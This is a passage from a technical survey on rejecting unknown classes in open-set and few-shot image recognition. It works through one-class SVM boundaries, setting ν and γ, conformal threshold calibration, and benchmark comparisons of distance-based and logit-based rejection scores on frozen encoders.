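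A query may fall inside several per-class boundaries, so there must be a rule for combining them. *Detecting and classifying scars, marks, and tattoos found in the wild* (Heflin, Scheirer and Boult, 2012) returns the label of every class that accepts the query. This is reasonable when an image can have several labels, but a camera-trap picture of one animal needs one species. *Open-Set Classification for Automated Genre Identification* (Pritsos and Stamatatos, 2013), which sorts web pages into genres such as blogs, news and e-shops, chooses the most confident of the accepting models.

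The "most confident" model may not belong to the class the query most resembles, because each model measures its score from its own boundary, ρ. Suppose the buffalo model has ρ = 0.90 and gives a query a weighted similarity of 0.91, while the lion model, fitted to a more varied class, has ρ = 0.50 and gives it 0.60. The query scores 0.10 for lion and only 0.01 for buffalo, so the rule picks lion, although the query is much more similar to the buffaloes. LibSVM also scales the weights to sum to νℓ instead of 1, which is why the scores printed in scikit-learn's documentation are around 2. At the same ν, a class with 50 examples can therefore score ten times as high as a class with five. Dividing each score by νℓ removes this effect. Classifying by prototype after the rejection step avoids both problems, since the one-class models are then used only to accept or reject the query.

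With per-class boundaries, the system also accepts an unknown if any one of the models does. If each of five models accepts 10% of unknowns and their mistakes are independent, the system accepts 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The threshold for each class therefore has to be stricter than it would be for one class alone, but each model has only a fifth of the support set to learn from.

In their web genre experiments, Pritsos and Stamatatos used per-class one-class SVMs as a baseline for an ensemble of classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the text features. Pritsos (2020), in *Open-set web genre identification*, concludes that the one-class SVMs are generally not competitive with the ensemble, but overtake it when openness is high, with very few known genres and varied unknown pages. A 5-way task in real use normally has high openness. However, these models used counts of words and character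 sequences, and the result may not hold for embeddings from a large pre-trained encoder.

### Three small cases

The three cases below are derivations from the formulas above, with invented similarities. They are not experimental results, which come later.

#### (a) One shot, one boundary per class

With a single support example, the constraint that the weights sum to 1 gives α₁ = 1. The example lies on the decision boundary, so ρ = K(x₁, x₁) = 1. The model accepts a query only if K(x₁, x) ≥ 1, which on unit-length embeddings means a cosine of exactly 1. If the example is a photograph of a buffalo, a second photograph of the same animal taken a moment later might have a cosine of 0.999 with it. With γ = 1, the kernel value is 0.998, so the model rejects the second photograph.

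With a single support example, the one-class SVM's cut-off rejects every query whose embedding differs from that example's, for any γ and any ν below 1. The score is still usable because it rises with the cosine between the query and the support example, so it ranks queries exactly as the prototype rule would.

#### (b) Five equidistant examples

Suppose a class has five support embeddings, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.75. This arrangement is less artificial in high dimensions than in two, because points in high-dimensional spaces are often roughly equidistant. With γ = 1, each pair has a kernel similarity of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607.

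The examples are interchangeable, so the dual gives each a weight of 0.2. The weighted similarity of any support example includes its similarity of 1 to itself:

ρ = (1 + 4 × 0.607)/5 = 0.685.

The model rejects a new member of the class whose cosine to each of the five support embeddings is 0.75, the same as their cosine to one another. The new member's score is 0.607, below the threshold of 0.685. In the ball picture, its squared distance from the centre is 0.472, while the squared radius is 0.315. To be accepted, a query equally similar to all five would need a cosine of at least 0.811 to each, which is closer than they are to one another.

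Changing ν does not move the boundary here, because the cap on each weight, 1/(5ν), is above the actual weight of 0.2 for every ν below 1. Changing γ does not get the query accepted either. If the similarity between any two examples, including the query, is k, then the query scores k, while the threshold is ρ = k + (1 − k)/5, which is always greater. The extra (1 − k)/5 comes from each support example's similarity to itself, which is not part of a new query's score.

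The scores still rank the queries correctly. An unknown with a cosine of 0.5 to all five examples scores exp(−1) = 0.368, below the genuine member's 0.607. Any cut-off between those values separates the two, but the default is above both and rejects every such query. AUROC on these queries would still be perfect, because it depends only on the ranking.

#### (c) Two classes behind one boundary

The pooled boundary has a different weakness. Suppose two large classes have a kernel similarity of 0.6 between members of the same class and 0.1 between members of different classes. With γ = 1 these correspond to cosines of about 0.74 and −0.15. By symmetry, each class gets half of the total weight, so a genuine query from either class scores

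0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

Since the classes are large, an example's similarity to itself adds almost nothing to its score, and ρ is also about 0.35. Suppose an unknown lies between the two classes, with a similarity of 0.38 to every training example. It scores 0.38, higher than the genuine queries do, and the model accepts it.

The pooled score ranks the unknown above the genuine queries, so any threshold that admits the genuine queries also admits the unknown. This happens because a buffalo query's low similarity to the lion examples reduces its score. A nearest-neighbour rule, which uses only the similarity to the closest training example, ranks them correctly, with 0.6 for a genuine query and 0.38 for the unknown. A separate boundary for each class also ranks them correctly, because averaging within one class gives the same two numbers.

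Changing γ can fix this case, unlike case (b). Doubling γ squares every similarity, so 0.6, 0.1 and 0.38 become 0.36, 0.01 and 0.144. The genuine query now scores 0.185 and the unknown 0.144, so they are in the right order.

### Choosing ν and γ

With few examples, ν is a coarse setting because the number of training examples outside the boundary must be a whole number. By Chang and colleagues' result, every ν below 0.2 gives the same boundary for a class of five, so searching over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 compares three identical models. For a pooled set of 25, all models with ν below 0.04 are identical, and ν = 0.1 allows at most two examples outside the boundary.

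A small ν suits a hand-checked support set. A larger ν gives some protection against a mislabelled picture but also discards good examples, and in a set of five, each one is a fifth of the data. Setting ν = 1 forces all the weights to be equal, so the score is the average similarity to every training example. Up to scaling, this is a Parzen window estimate of the density of the data, as Weinstein's slides note. In case (b) the weights were equal at every ν, so the one-class SVM and the Parzen estimate ranked queries identically.

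γ matters more because it changes the kind of rule the model applies. When γ is small, exp(−2γ(1 − cos)) is almost exactly 1 − 2γ(1 − cos), which is linear in the cosine. Averaging it over the support embeddings then gives the same ranking as the cosine to their weighted mean, so the model behaves much like a prototype. When γ is large, similarity falls so fast that only the closest support vector counts, and the model behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule. This is why a larger γ fixed case (c).

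γ can also be too large. In case (b) with γ = 10, the kernel similarity between support examples falls to 0.007 and ρ falls to 0.205. The prototype, at the centre of the class, has a cosine of 0.894 to each example but scores only 0.121, which is below ρ. The model therefore rejects the centre of the class and accepts five separate regions around the support examples.

Software defaults differ enough to change the results:

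| Software | Default ν | Default γ | Approximate γ for centred unit-length embeddings of 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, current | 0.5 | 1/(number of features × variance) | 1 |
| scikit-learn before version 0.22 | 0.5 | 1/(number of features) | 0.0005 |

The last column follows from the vectors' unit length. The squares of a vector's 2,048 entries sum to 1, so if the entries average about zero, their variance is about 1/2,048, and multiplying by the number of features gives about 1. The current default, gamma='scale', is the reciprocal of this product, so it is also about 1 for any embedding of this kind, whether the class is tight or loose. It therefore adapts to the data less than its name suggests.

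The older formula is risky on unit-length embeddings. LibSVM also uses it, according to the usage notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. With γ = 1/2,048, even opposite points on the sphere have a similarity of 0.998. The similarities in case (b) would all be above 0.9997 and would differ by less than scikit-learn's default stopping tolerance of 0.001, so the solver may stop before it adjusts the weights.

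IBM's *One-Class SVM node Expert* refers users to the scikit-learn documentation for details but sets ν to 0.1 by default instead of 0.5, so the same five embeddings can give different boundaries in the two products. A study that reports only "a one-class SVM with default settings" therefore doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

Choosing the settings from the data is difficult because examples of one class support the boundary from one side only (Tax and Duin, 2001), so we cannot tell from them how tightly it should fit. If we pick the γ that accepts the most held-out buffaloes, we favour the loosest boundary, and a model that accepts everything gets the best possible score.

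With several known classes, some of them can stand in for unknowns when choosing a classifier's settings. Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues (2019), in *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification*, tested this idea on identifying which camera model took a picture. They compared three protocols. The Closed protocol validates on known classes only. The Open protocol treats some of the known classes as unknown during the search for settings. The NetOpen protocol is designed for features from a neural network and requires more data. Open and NetOpen performed equally well, so they recommend Open because it needs less data.

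The Open protocol carries over easily to a 5-way 5-shot task. The model is fitted to the elephants, rhinoceroses, lions and hippopotamuses, and the five buffaloes are scored as unknowns. Repeating this with each species left out in turn gives 25 scores for stand-in unknowns without new pictures. The scores are only a rough guide, since a buffalo may be easier or harder to tell from the other four species than a zebra is from all five.

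### Calibrating the threshold

Cases (a) and (b) suggest keeping the one-class SVM's score and replacing its threshold. This is easy in scikit-learn because score_samples returns the weighted sum without subtracting ρ, so a user can apply any cut-off.

We can't set the new threshold from the scores of the examples used in fitting, because each example's similarity to itself raises its score. Leave-one-out scoring avoids this by fitting the model to all but one of the examples, scoring the one left out, and repeating for each example. In case (b), every left-out example scores 0.607, the same score a genuine new query gets from the full model. The default rule would have rejected all five, since ρ is 0.705 with four examples. A threshold just below 0.607 accepts them all and still rejects the unknown at 0.368. Real classes are less regular, and five left-out scores give only a rough idea of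 how low a genuine query may score.

To guarantee a false-rejection rate of at most α (here not the SVM's weights), we need known examples that were not used in the fitting. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, provides the standard rule. We compute the rejection scores of n such calibration examples and add infinity to the list. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) gives the threshold as the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest entry, where the brackets mean rounding up.

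With α = 0.05 and n = 19, this is the 19th smallest entry, because 0.95 × 20 = 19. The threshold is therefore the largest calibration score. With n = 18, 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. The 19th entry is then infinity, so the detector accepts every query.

The minimum of 19 doesn't depend on this particular formula. Suppose the calibration examples and a new known query come from the same source, their order carries no information, and there are no ties. The query is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it is the most foreign with probability 1/(n + 1). A threshold at the largest calibration score rejects it in exactly that case. With 18 examples the probability is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is too high. Moving the threshold slightly beyond the largest score doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee must hold for every distribution, including those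 where the most foreign score is nearly always far beyond the others.

The same reasoning gives a minimum of nine examples for a 10% guarantee and 99 for a 1% guarantee. With five examples, the lowest rate we can guarantee is 1/6, or 16.7%. In a 5-way 5-shot task, setting aside 19 of the 25 support examples for calibration leaves six to fit the model, about one per species. The guarantee also covers known queries only as a group, so guaranteeing at most 5% false rejections for each species separately would require 19 calibration examples per species, or 95 in all. Refitting the model for every query, with the query included, avoids splitting the data, but the ranking argument still applies, so the minimum is still 19.

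The 5% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 19, the true false-rejection rate may be quite different. It exceeds 10% if all 19 examples fall among the least foreign 90% of knowns, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, we need at least 59 examples, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

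*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examined this difference in simulations. Each simulated practitioner had one calibration set and tried to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, at 10%. A correction that accounts for random variation between calibration sets achieved this for at least 90% of the practitioners. The ordinary method did so only when the calibration set was very large.

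None of these guarantees limits how many unknowns the system accepts. They also assume that the calibration set contains only genuine knowns. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* shows why outliers in that set tend to make the ordinary method too cautious about rejecting inputs. Their high scores raise the threshold, so the false-rejection rate drops below its target and the detector misses more unknowns. With 19 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the largest score in the set, so a single zebra mislabelled as a buffalo could determine it.

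## Other rejection scores and their results on large pre-trained encoders

A calibrated threshold works with any rejection score, so many other scores can replace the one-class SVM's. The table lists the common ones. In the formulas, x is the query's embedding, the zᵢ are the logits a trained classifier gives it, the pᵢ are the softmax probabilities, and μ_c is the prototype of class c. A higher score means the query is less like the known classes.

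| Score | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 1 − max pᵢ | a trained classifier |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zᵢ) | a trained classifier |
| Cosine to the nearest prototype | 1 − max cos(x, μ_c) | one mean per class |
| k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance | average distance from x to the k closest training embeddings | every training embedding, but no labels |
| Mahalanobis distance | min (x − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_c) | class means and a shared covariance matrix Σ |
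| Mahalanobis++ | the same, after scaling every embedding to length 1 | the same |
| ViM | exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σ exp(zᵢ)), where v measures how far x lies outside the main directions of the training data | a trained classifier and enough embeddings to find those directions |
| Pooled one-class SVM | 1 − Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) | support vectors and their weights, but no labels |

### Logits, distances and residuals

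Energy depends on the overall size of the logits, which MSP ignores. The buffalo (logits 5, 2 and 1) and the zebra (logits 1, −2 and −3) have identical softmax probabilities, but their energies are −5.07 and −1.07, so a threshold between the two rejects the zebra. The maximum logit score, −max zᵢ, gives −5 and −1, close to the energies because the largest logit dominates the sum inside the logarithm.

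Energy has a weak basis, though, because it depends on the overall level of the logits. Ordinary training does not fix that level, since the loss it minimises depends only on the softmax probabilities. *Open Horizons* prints the energy formula without its minus sign, but its energy thresholds are negative (−11.6 for one encoder), so the experiments presumably used the usual form. Anyone who applied the printed formula would reject the most familiar queries first.

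The k-NN score in *Open Horizons* averages the distances to the five nearest training embeddings. Another common version uses only the distance to the k-th nearest. In a 5-shot task, k should not exceed five, since a sixth neighbour must come from another class.

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the classes vary more. Its covariance matrix Σ is computed from the deviations of all training examples from their own class means. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction of Σ, and aᵢ is the query's deviation from the class mean in that direction, the squared distance is Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ, where this Σ denotes a sum over i. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the variance is 4, and 16 where the variance is 0.25.

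A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the query's distance to a single Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) fitted to all the training data. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give a reason to do this. For a mixture model that always reserves some probability for an unseen class, they prove that relative Mahalanobis distance closely tracks the model's log-odds that a query belongs to a known class. The proof assumes many examples per class and class means that are spread much more widely than the examples within each class.

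ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines logits with embeddings. According to *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), it measures the part of the query that lies outside the main directions of the training data and turns the length of that part into the logit of an extra, virtual class. The score is the softmax probability of that class. If a zebra has logits of 5, 2 and 1, the score is 0.04 with a virtual logit of 2 and 0.72 with a virtual logit of 6. OpenMax also adds a logit for "unknown", but derives it from the other logits, so it cannot use information that the last layer has discarded.

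Most of these distance scores use only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon observed that a known query tends to be close to one class and about equally far from all the others, while an unknown query's distances vary less from class to class. Their method adds the variance of the distances to the Mahalanobis++ score. With five known classes, that variance would be computed from only five distances.

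### Three animals, seven scores

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the scores can disagree. Four buffalo examples are at (4, 2), (8, 2), (6, 2.5) and (6, 1.5), and four lions have the same coordinates with the second one negated. The prototypes are (6, 2) and (6, −2). The shared covariance has a variance of 2 along the first axis and 0.125 along the second, so both classes are long and thin. A linear classifier gives a point (a, b) a buffalo logit of 0.5a + b and a lion logit of 0.5a − b.

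The queries are a new buffalo at (9, 2), a zebra at (6, 0.8) and a giraffe at (6, 6). The one-class SVM in the last row is trained only on the buffaloes, with γ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1.

| Rejection score | Buffalo (known) | Zebra (unknown) | Giraffe (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.018 | 0.168 | 0.000006 |
| Energy | −6.52 | −3.98 | −9.00 |
| Cosine to the nearest prototype | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.106 |
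| Euclidean distance to the nearest prototype | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | 4.5 | 11.5 | 128 |
| One-class SVM | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

MSP and energy both rank the giraffe as the most familiar of the three because it lies far from the lions on the buffalo side, which makes the classifier very confident. The distance scores all identify the giraffe as unfamiliar, but Euclidean distance, nearest-neighbour distance and the one-class SVM with an RBF kernel misjudge the zebra because they treat the two axes alike. Buffaloes vary a lot along the first axis and hardly at all along the second, so a deviation of 3 along the first is less unusual than one of 1.2 along the second.

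Mahalanobis distance ranks all three queries correctly because it accounts for the shape of the class. Cosine also ranks them correctly, but only because the buffaloes differ mostly in the length of their embeddings, which cosine ignores.

The one-class SVM can use the same information if each coordinate is first divided by its within-class standard deviation. This step, called whitening, turns the Euclidean distance inside the kernel into a Mahalanobis distance. A one-class SVM fitted to the whitened buffalo embeddings, with the same γ and ν, gives the buffalo query a rejection score of 0.79 and the zebra 0.96, which is the right order. Whitening does require the SVM to have a covariance matrix as well.

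### Estimating a covariance from a few examples

The covariance matrix of 512-dimensional embeddings has 131,328 distinct entries, but a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 examples from which to estimate them. The deviations of a class's five examples from their mean sum to zero, so each class contributes at most four independent directions, and five classes contribute at most 20. The estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 492 directions. This makes the matrix singular, so it has no inverse, which Mahalanobis distance requires. With one shot per class, every example equals its class mean and the whole matrix is zero.

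A variance of zero here means only that these five buffaloes didn't differ in that direction, and a new buffalo almost certainly will differ from them.

With more examples than dimensions, the matrix is generally invertible, but its inverse may still be unreliable. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) points out that a new dataset may use only a small part of the space that a large encoder learned. The variance in the unused directions is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies noise.

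Shrinkage is the usual remedy. It replaces Σ with

(1 − a)Σ + a m I

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance over all directions, and a is between 0 and 1. Every direction now has some variance, so the inverse exists. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which *Open Horizons* uses, estimates a good value of a from the data.

Suppose the 20 directions in which the 25 examples vary each have a variance of 1, so that m = 20/512, or 0.039. With a = 0.5, the variance becomes 0.52 in those 20 directions and 0.02 in the other 492. A squared deviation in an unobserved direction still counts about 27 times as much as an equal one in an observed direction. With a = 0.9 the ratio drops to about 4, and with a = 1 the score is Euclidean distance, up to scale. A heavily shrunk Mahalanobis score is therefore close to the prototype rule.

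Bolluyt and Comaniciu remove the low-variance directions instead. Their reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance (ReMaD) keeps the directions with the most within-class variance until they account for 99% of the total. It stops at 95% if the variance is spread over many directions, meaning that the last direction kept at 95% has more than 1% of the variance of the largest. The method does not require a validation set.

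In the 5-way 5-shot example, this rule would keep 19 directions and ignore 493. A query that differed from the average buffalo only in the ignored directions would get a distance of zero, the same as a perfect match. The unmodified distance makes the opposite error by giving unobserved directions infinite weight. Bolluyt and Comaniciu used full training sets and left few-shot use to future work.

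Whether it is safe to ignore some directions depends on where the unknowns differ from the knowns. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) recomputed the distance using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some encoders needed only a few of the highest-variance directions, but one vision transformer detected unknowns best using mainly the lowest-variance ones, which ReMaD would discard. ViM also uses the residual, although it defines its main directions from the data as a whole rather than from the variation within classes.

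Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes reduces the data needed from each class. Linderman and colleagues compared the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs, in the embedding space of a vision transformer. The classes' covariance matrices differed by more than chance would explain. Their alternative gives each class its own matrix but pulls it towards the shared one. Roughly, if the shared matrix counts as 95 examples and a class has five of its own, those five get 5% of the weight. An algorithm sets the strength of the pull from the data. They report the clearest gains when classes differ in covariance and have relatively few examples. Full matrices can still overfit, so they also tested a version that uses only variances.

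### Comparisons with ample data

*Open Horizons*, a class project at the University of Arizona, treated the first six classes of CIFAR-10 as known and the other four as unknown. It trained a linear classifier on each of three frozen encoders: CLIP and the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. It then compared four rejection scores on 6,000 test images from the known classes and the images from the unknown classes.

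| AUROC, % | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.1 | 65.7 | 84.5 |
| Energy | 64.6 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.1 | 49.1 | 87.7 |
| k-NN | 52.6 | 50.9 | 88.0 |

The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of score. With CLIP, the three best scores are within half a point of one another, too close to rank on a single split of ten classes. The study recommends energy as the most stable. Its FPR@95 figures give the share of known images rejected when the system rejects 95% of the unknowns, the reverse of the definition used here. At that threshold, CLIP kept 62% of the known images with energy and 48% with Mahalanobis distance.

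The results for the convolutional networks look suspicious, since a Mahalanobis AUROC of 48% is slightly worse than guessing. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, also tested a frozen ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and got 94.3% with k-NN and 88.4% with Mahalanobis++. Their test was easier, since all ten classes were known and the unknowns came from other datasets. But their linear classifier on ResNet-50 embeddings also labelled 91.5% of images from the ten classes correctly, whereas a partly trained ResNet-50 elsewhere in *Open Horizons* reached only 61.4% on seven classes. The *Open Horizons* embeddings may have been poor, perhaps because of how the images were prepared, so the paper's evidence against distance scores on convolutional networks is weak.

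De la Jara and colleagues compared 38 frozen encoders on five sets of known classes. Their near-perfect k-NN and Mahalanobis results were on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where k-NN distance had an AUROC of at least 99.6% with every encoder and Mahalanobis++ at least 99.9%. The unknowns included clothing, textures and natural photographs, which are easy to tell from digits. AUROC fell quickly on harder data, for example with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and with a larger CLIP model than the one in *Open Horizons*.

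| Known classes (AUROC, %) | DINOv2: MSP | DINOv2: k-NN | DINOv2: Mahalanobis++ | CLIP: MSP | CLIP: k-NN | CLIP: Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 92.7 | 94.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 92.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.3 | 73.2 | 69.5 | 74.6 |

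CIFAR-10 is still fairly easy, with Mahalanobis++ scoring between 88.4% and 99.0% across the 38 encoders. On ImageNet-1K it scores between 61.8% and 94.1%. CLIP does well when there are ten or a hundred known classes of small photographs but falls far behind DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K, which is evidence against it being the best encoder for rejection. When the k-NN threshold accepted 95% of the knowns on ImageNet-1K, a smaller CLIP model accepted 95.7% of the unknowns, which is no better than rejecting images at random.

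The study proposes a second rejection score, based on how an image's representation changes across the encoder's layers, to complement scores based on the final embedding. A small network learns from known images to predict each layer's state from the previous one, and the size of its errors is the score. Adding this score lowered the FPR@95 of k-NN by 8.75 points on average and that of Mahalanobis++ by 4.33, excluding MNIST, where there was almost no room to improve. Using random noise as the second score did not help. The method needs access to the encoder's intermediate layers, so it cannot work from stored embeddings alone. The experiments used at least 50 training images per class.

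Janiak and colleagues compared more scores, but only with ImageNet-1K as the known classes. The next table shows FPR@95 averaged over 21 encoders. The first column covers five sets of unknowns, and the second covers only one of them, NINCO. People have checked NINCO's images to confirm that none shows a known class.

| Score | Average FPR@95 over five sets, % | FPR@95 on NINCO, % |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.6 | 55.8 |
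| Maximum logit | 49.6 | 63.5 |
| k-NN | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| ViM | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3 | 42.8 |

On average, distance-based scores do much better than logit-based ones. ViM ties with Mahalanobis++ over the five sets but does worse than k-NN on NINCO. Even the best scores accept more than a third of the unknowns, which would be far too many for most uses.

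Results also differ widely between encoders, which the averages don't show. With one version of the EVA-02 encoder, ViM accepted 32.9% of the unknowns, Mahalanobis++ 50.6% and k-NN 55.0%. Scaling embeddings to length 1 cut the Mahalanobis figure from 43.6% to 29.8% for one encoder but raised it from 25.3% to 28.2% for another. The score with the best published average may therefore not be the best one for a particular encoder.

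To deal with this, Janiak and colleagues divide each embedding x by ‖x‖^β. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++, but other values, even negative ones, sometimes work better. They choose β from known images only, using the number of directions in which the data spreads out around a typical point and how steeply the within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next. Across encoders, detection tends to be better when the product of these two quantities is low. But for a single encoder, their rule usually gives a β where the product is high, and sometimes one where it is low. They note, fairly, that a pattern across encoders need not hold within one, but this leaves the rule with little theoretical support. Its average FPR@95 was 37.2%, compared with 37.6% for Mahalanobis++, so always setting β = 1 works nearly as well.

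Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested ReMaD on three CLIP-type encoders (OpenAI's original CLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2) and four sets of known classes. They divided the unknowns into near ones, which resemble the known classes, and far ones, which do not. ReMaD had a higher AUROC than both Euclidean and ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of the 24 comparisons.

Most of ReMaD's gain over Euclidean distance came from using a covariance matrix. On MIDOG, a set of microscope images of breast cancer, CLIP's AUROC on near unknowns was 60.0% with Euclidean distance, 88.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 88.7% with ReMaD. Rank reduction helped more on ImageNet-1K, where it added about two points for near unknowns and six for far ones. Bolluyt and Comaniciu did not compare ReMaD with Mahalanobis++, k-NN or shrinkage, so it is unclear whether rank reduction works better than these simpler choices.

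### Class names as prototypes

Encoders such as CLIP map text and images into the same space, so a caption can serve as a prototype. To recognize buffaloes, the system embeds "a photo of a buffalo" and computes its cosine with the image's embedding. One minus the highest cosine over all the captions is a rejection score that requires no support examples. Some methods apply softmax to the cosines first, which gives the score the same weakness as MSP.

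Captions help only if the encoder has learned to associate their words with the right images. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested captions for closed-set classification, though not for rejection. On CIFAR-10, captions labelled 88% to 94% of the images correctly, compared with 95% to 97% for ReMaD, which had a full training set. On MIDOG, whose three classes are dividing cells, lookalike cells and background tissue, captions labelled only 22% to 31% of the images correctly, while guessing would get about a third. ReMaD reached 81% to 84% on the same embeddings, so the encoders did separate the three classes, but the captions did not identify them.

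Captions suit a wildlife camera better, since the web images used to train encoders probably include many buffaloes labeled by name. The camera's owners could also write captions for unwanted animals they expect, such as zebras, and reject any picture whose best match is one of those captions. This turns part of the open-set problem back into a closed-set one, but it doesn't help with animals the owners didn't anticipate.

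### Does a better classifier reject better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?*, argued that much of the effort spent on specialised open-set methods was unnecessary. They found that a network's closed-set accuracy was highly correlated with its ability to reject unknown classes, across loss functions and architectures, on the usual small benchmarks and on ImageNet. They then improved the training of ordinary classifiers to raise their accuracy, and rejected inputs whose maximum logit was low. This method matched or beat the best published results on several benchmarks. When they gave the leading specialised method the same training improvements, it was only marginally better than the ordinary classifier.

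The claim is harder to apply to frozen encoders. Vaze and colleagues could improve a network by training it better on the known classes, but with a frozen encoder the only option is to choose a different one. Encoders differ in many ways besides accuracy, including architecture and training data.

Figures for individual encoders from Janiak and colleagues suggest that the link between an encoder's accuracy and how well it detects unknowns depends on the rejection score. Across the 21 encoders, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average FPR@95 is about −0.8 for k-NN and −0.6 for Mahalanobis++, so more accurate encoders tended to accept fewer unknowns with these scores. The correlation is only −0.3 for MSP and +0.2 for maximum logit, the score that Vaze and colleagues used. Higher accuracy therefore seems to go with embeddings that are better for rejection, but not with better logits.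 Janiak and colleagues themselves conclude that accuracy is not a reliable guide, since encoders more than ten points apart in accuracy may detect unknowns equally well.

Two versions of the encoder BEiT v2 show why the logits are so unpredictable. The version fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had an accuracy of 85.5%, and maximum logit accepted 50.7% of the unknowns. The version fine-tuned on the much larger ImageNet-21K had almost the same accuracy, 85.1%, but maximum logit accepted only 25.8%. One of the five sets of unknowns, SSB-hard, takes its images from the roughly 21,000 categories in ImageNet-21K, so the second version had probably trained on labelled examples of classes that count as unknown in the test.

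In most results on large pre-trained encoders, a class can be unknown to the classifier but familiar to the encoder. This is a realistic test for a wildlife camera that photographs a zebra, but it gives little evidence of how the same system would handle something the encoder has never seen.

The ReMaD results also show that, on three of the four datasets, the most accurate encoder was not the best at rejecting near unknowns. On MIDOG, SigLIP 2 had the highest accuracy, 84.1%, but the lowest AUROC, 81.8%, while CLIP had an accuracy of 80.9% and an AUROC of 88.7%. Three encoders are too few to establish a trend, but this example shows that accuracy alone is not enough to choose an encoder.

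### Where a one-class SVM would fit

None of these four comparisons included a one-class SVM. The computation required may be part of the reason. A pooled model for ImageNet-1K with 50 images per class would have to handle a similarity matrix with 2.5 billion entries for its 50,000 embeddings. With ν = 0.1, it would also keep at least 5,000 support vectors. However, fitting one model per class would take little computation, as would fitting a model to a support set of 25 embeddings.

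Published results for similar rules give some idea of how a one-class SVM would perform. With a large γ, it behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule. In the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, k-NN accepted 42.3% of the unknowns, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 37.6%. If γ is small and each class has its own SVM, the method behaves like a nearest-prototype rule. Bolluyt and Comaniciu tested such a rule with Euclidean distance, and it did worse than Mahalanobis distance in nearly every case. An intermediate γ might beat both extremes, but without whitening the embeddings first, the kernel would still treat all directions alike.

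With ample data, a plain one-class SVM would probably perform worse than Mahalanobis++. But the advantage of Mahalanobis++ comes from its covariance matrix, and five examples per class are too few to determine most of that matrix.

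## Benchmarks with one to five examples per class

*Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues, 2023) tested a one-class SVM and more than a dozen other methods on few-shot tasks. The SVM performed almost as well as a nearest-neighbour rule when each class had one example, but much worse than that rule when each class had five.

### The direct comparison

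The test images came from two subsets of ImageNet, mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and tiered-ImageNet (608 classes). The main encoder was a frozen ResNet-12, a small convolutional network trained on some of the classes in each subset, called the base classes. All the tests used other classes, so the encoder had not been trained on either the known or the unknown ones.

Each task had five known classes, with one or five support examples per class, and five unknown classes. The queries were 15 images from each of the ten classes, so 75 were from known classes and 75 from unknown ones. For the methods in the table below, Boudiaf and colleagues subtracted the mean embedding of the base classes from every embedding and scaled the result to length 1. They chose each method's settings by a grid search on the validation classes of mini-ImageNet and used those settings in all other experiments.

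| AUROC, % | mini-ImageNet, 1 shot | mini-ImageNet, 5 shots | tiered-ImageNet, 1 shot | tiered-ImageNet, 5 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 70.9 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| PCA | 67.2 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Isolation forest | 55.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 62.3 |
| One-class SVM | 69.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
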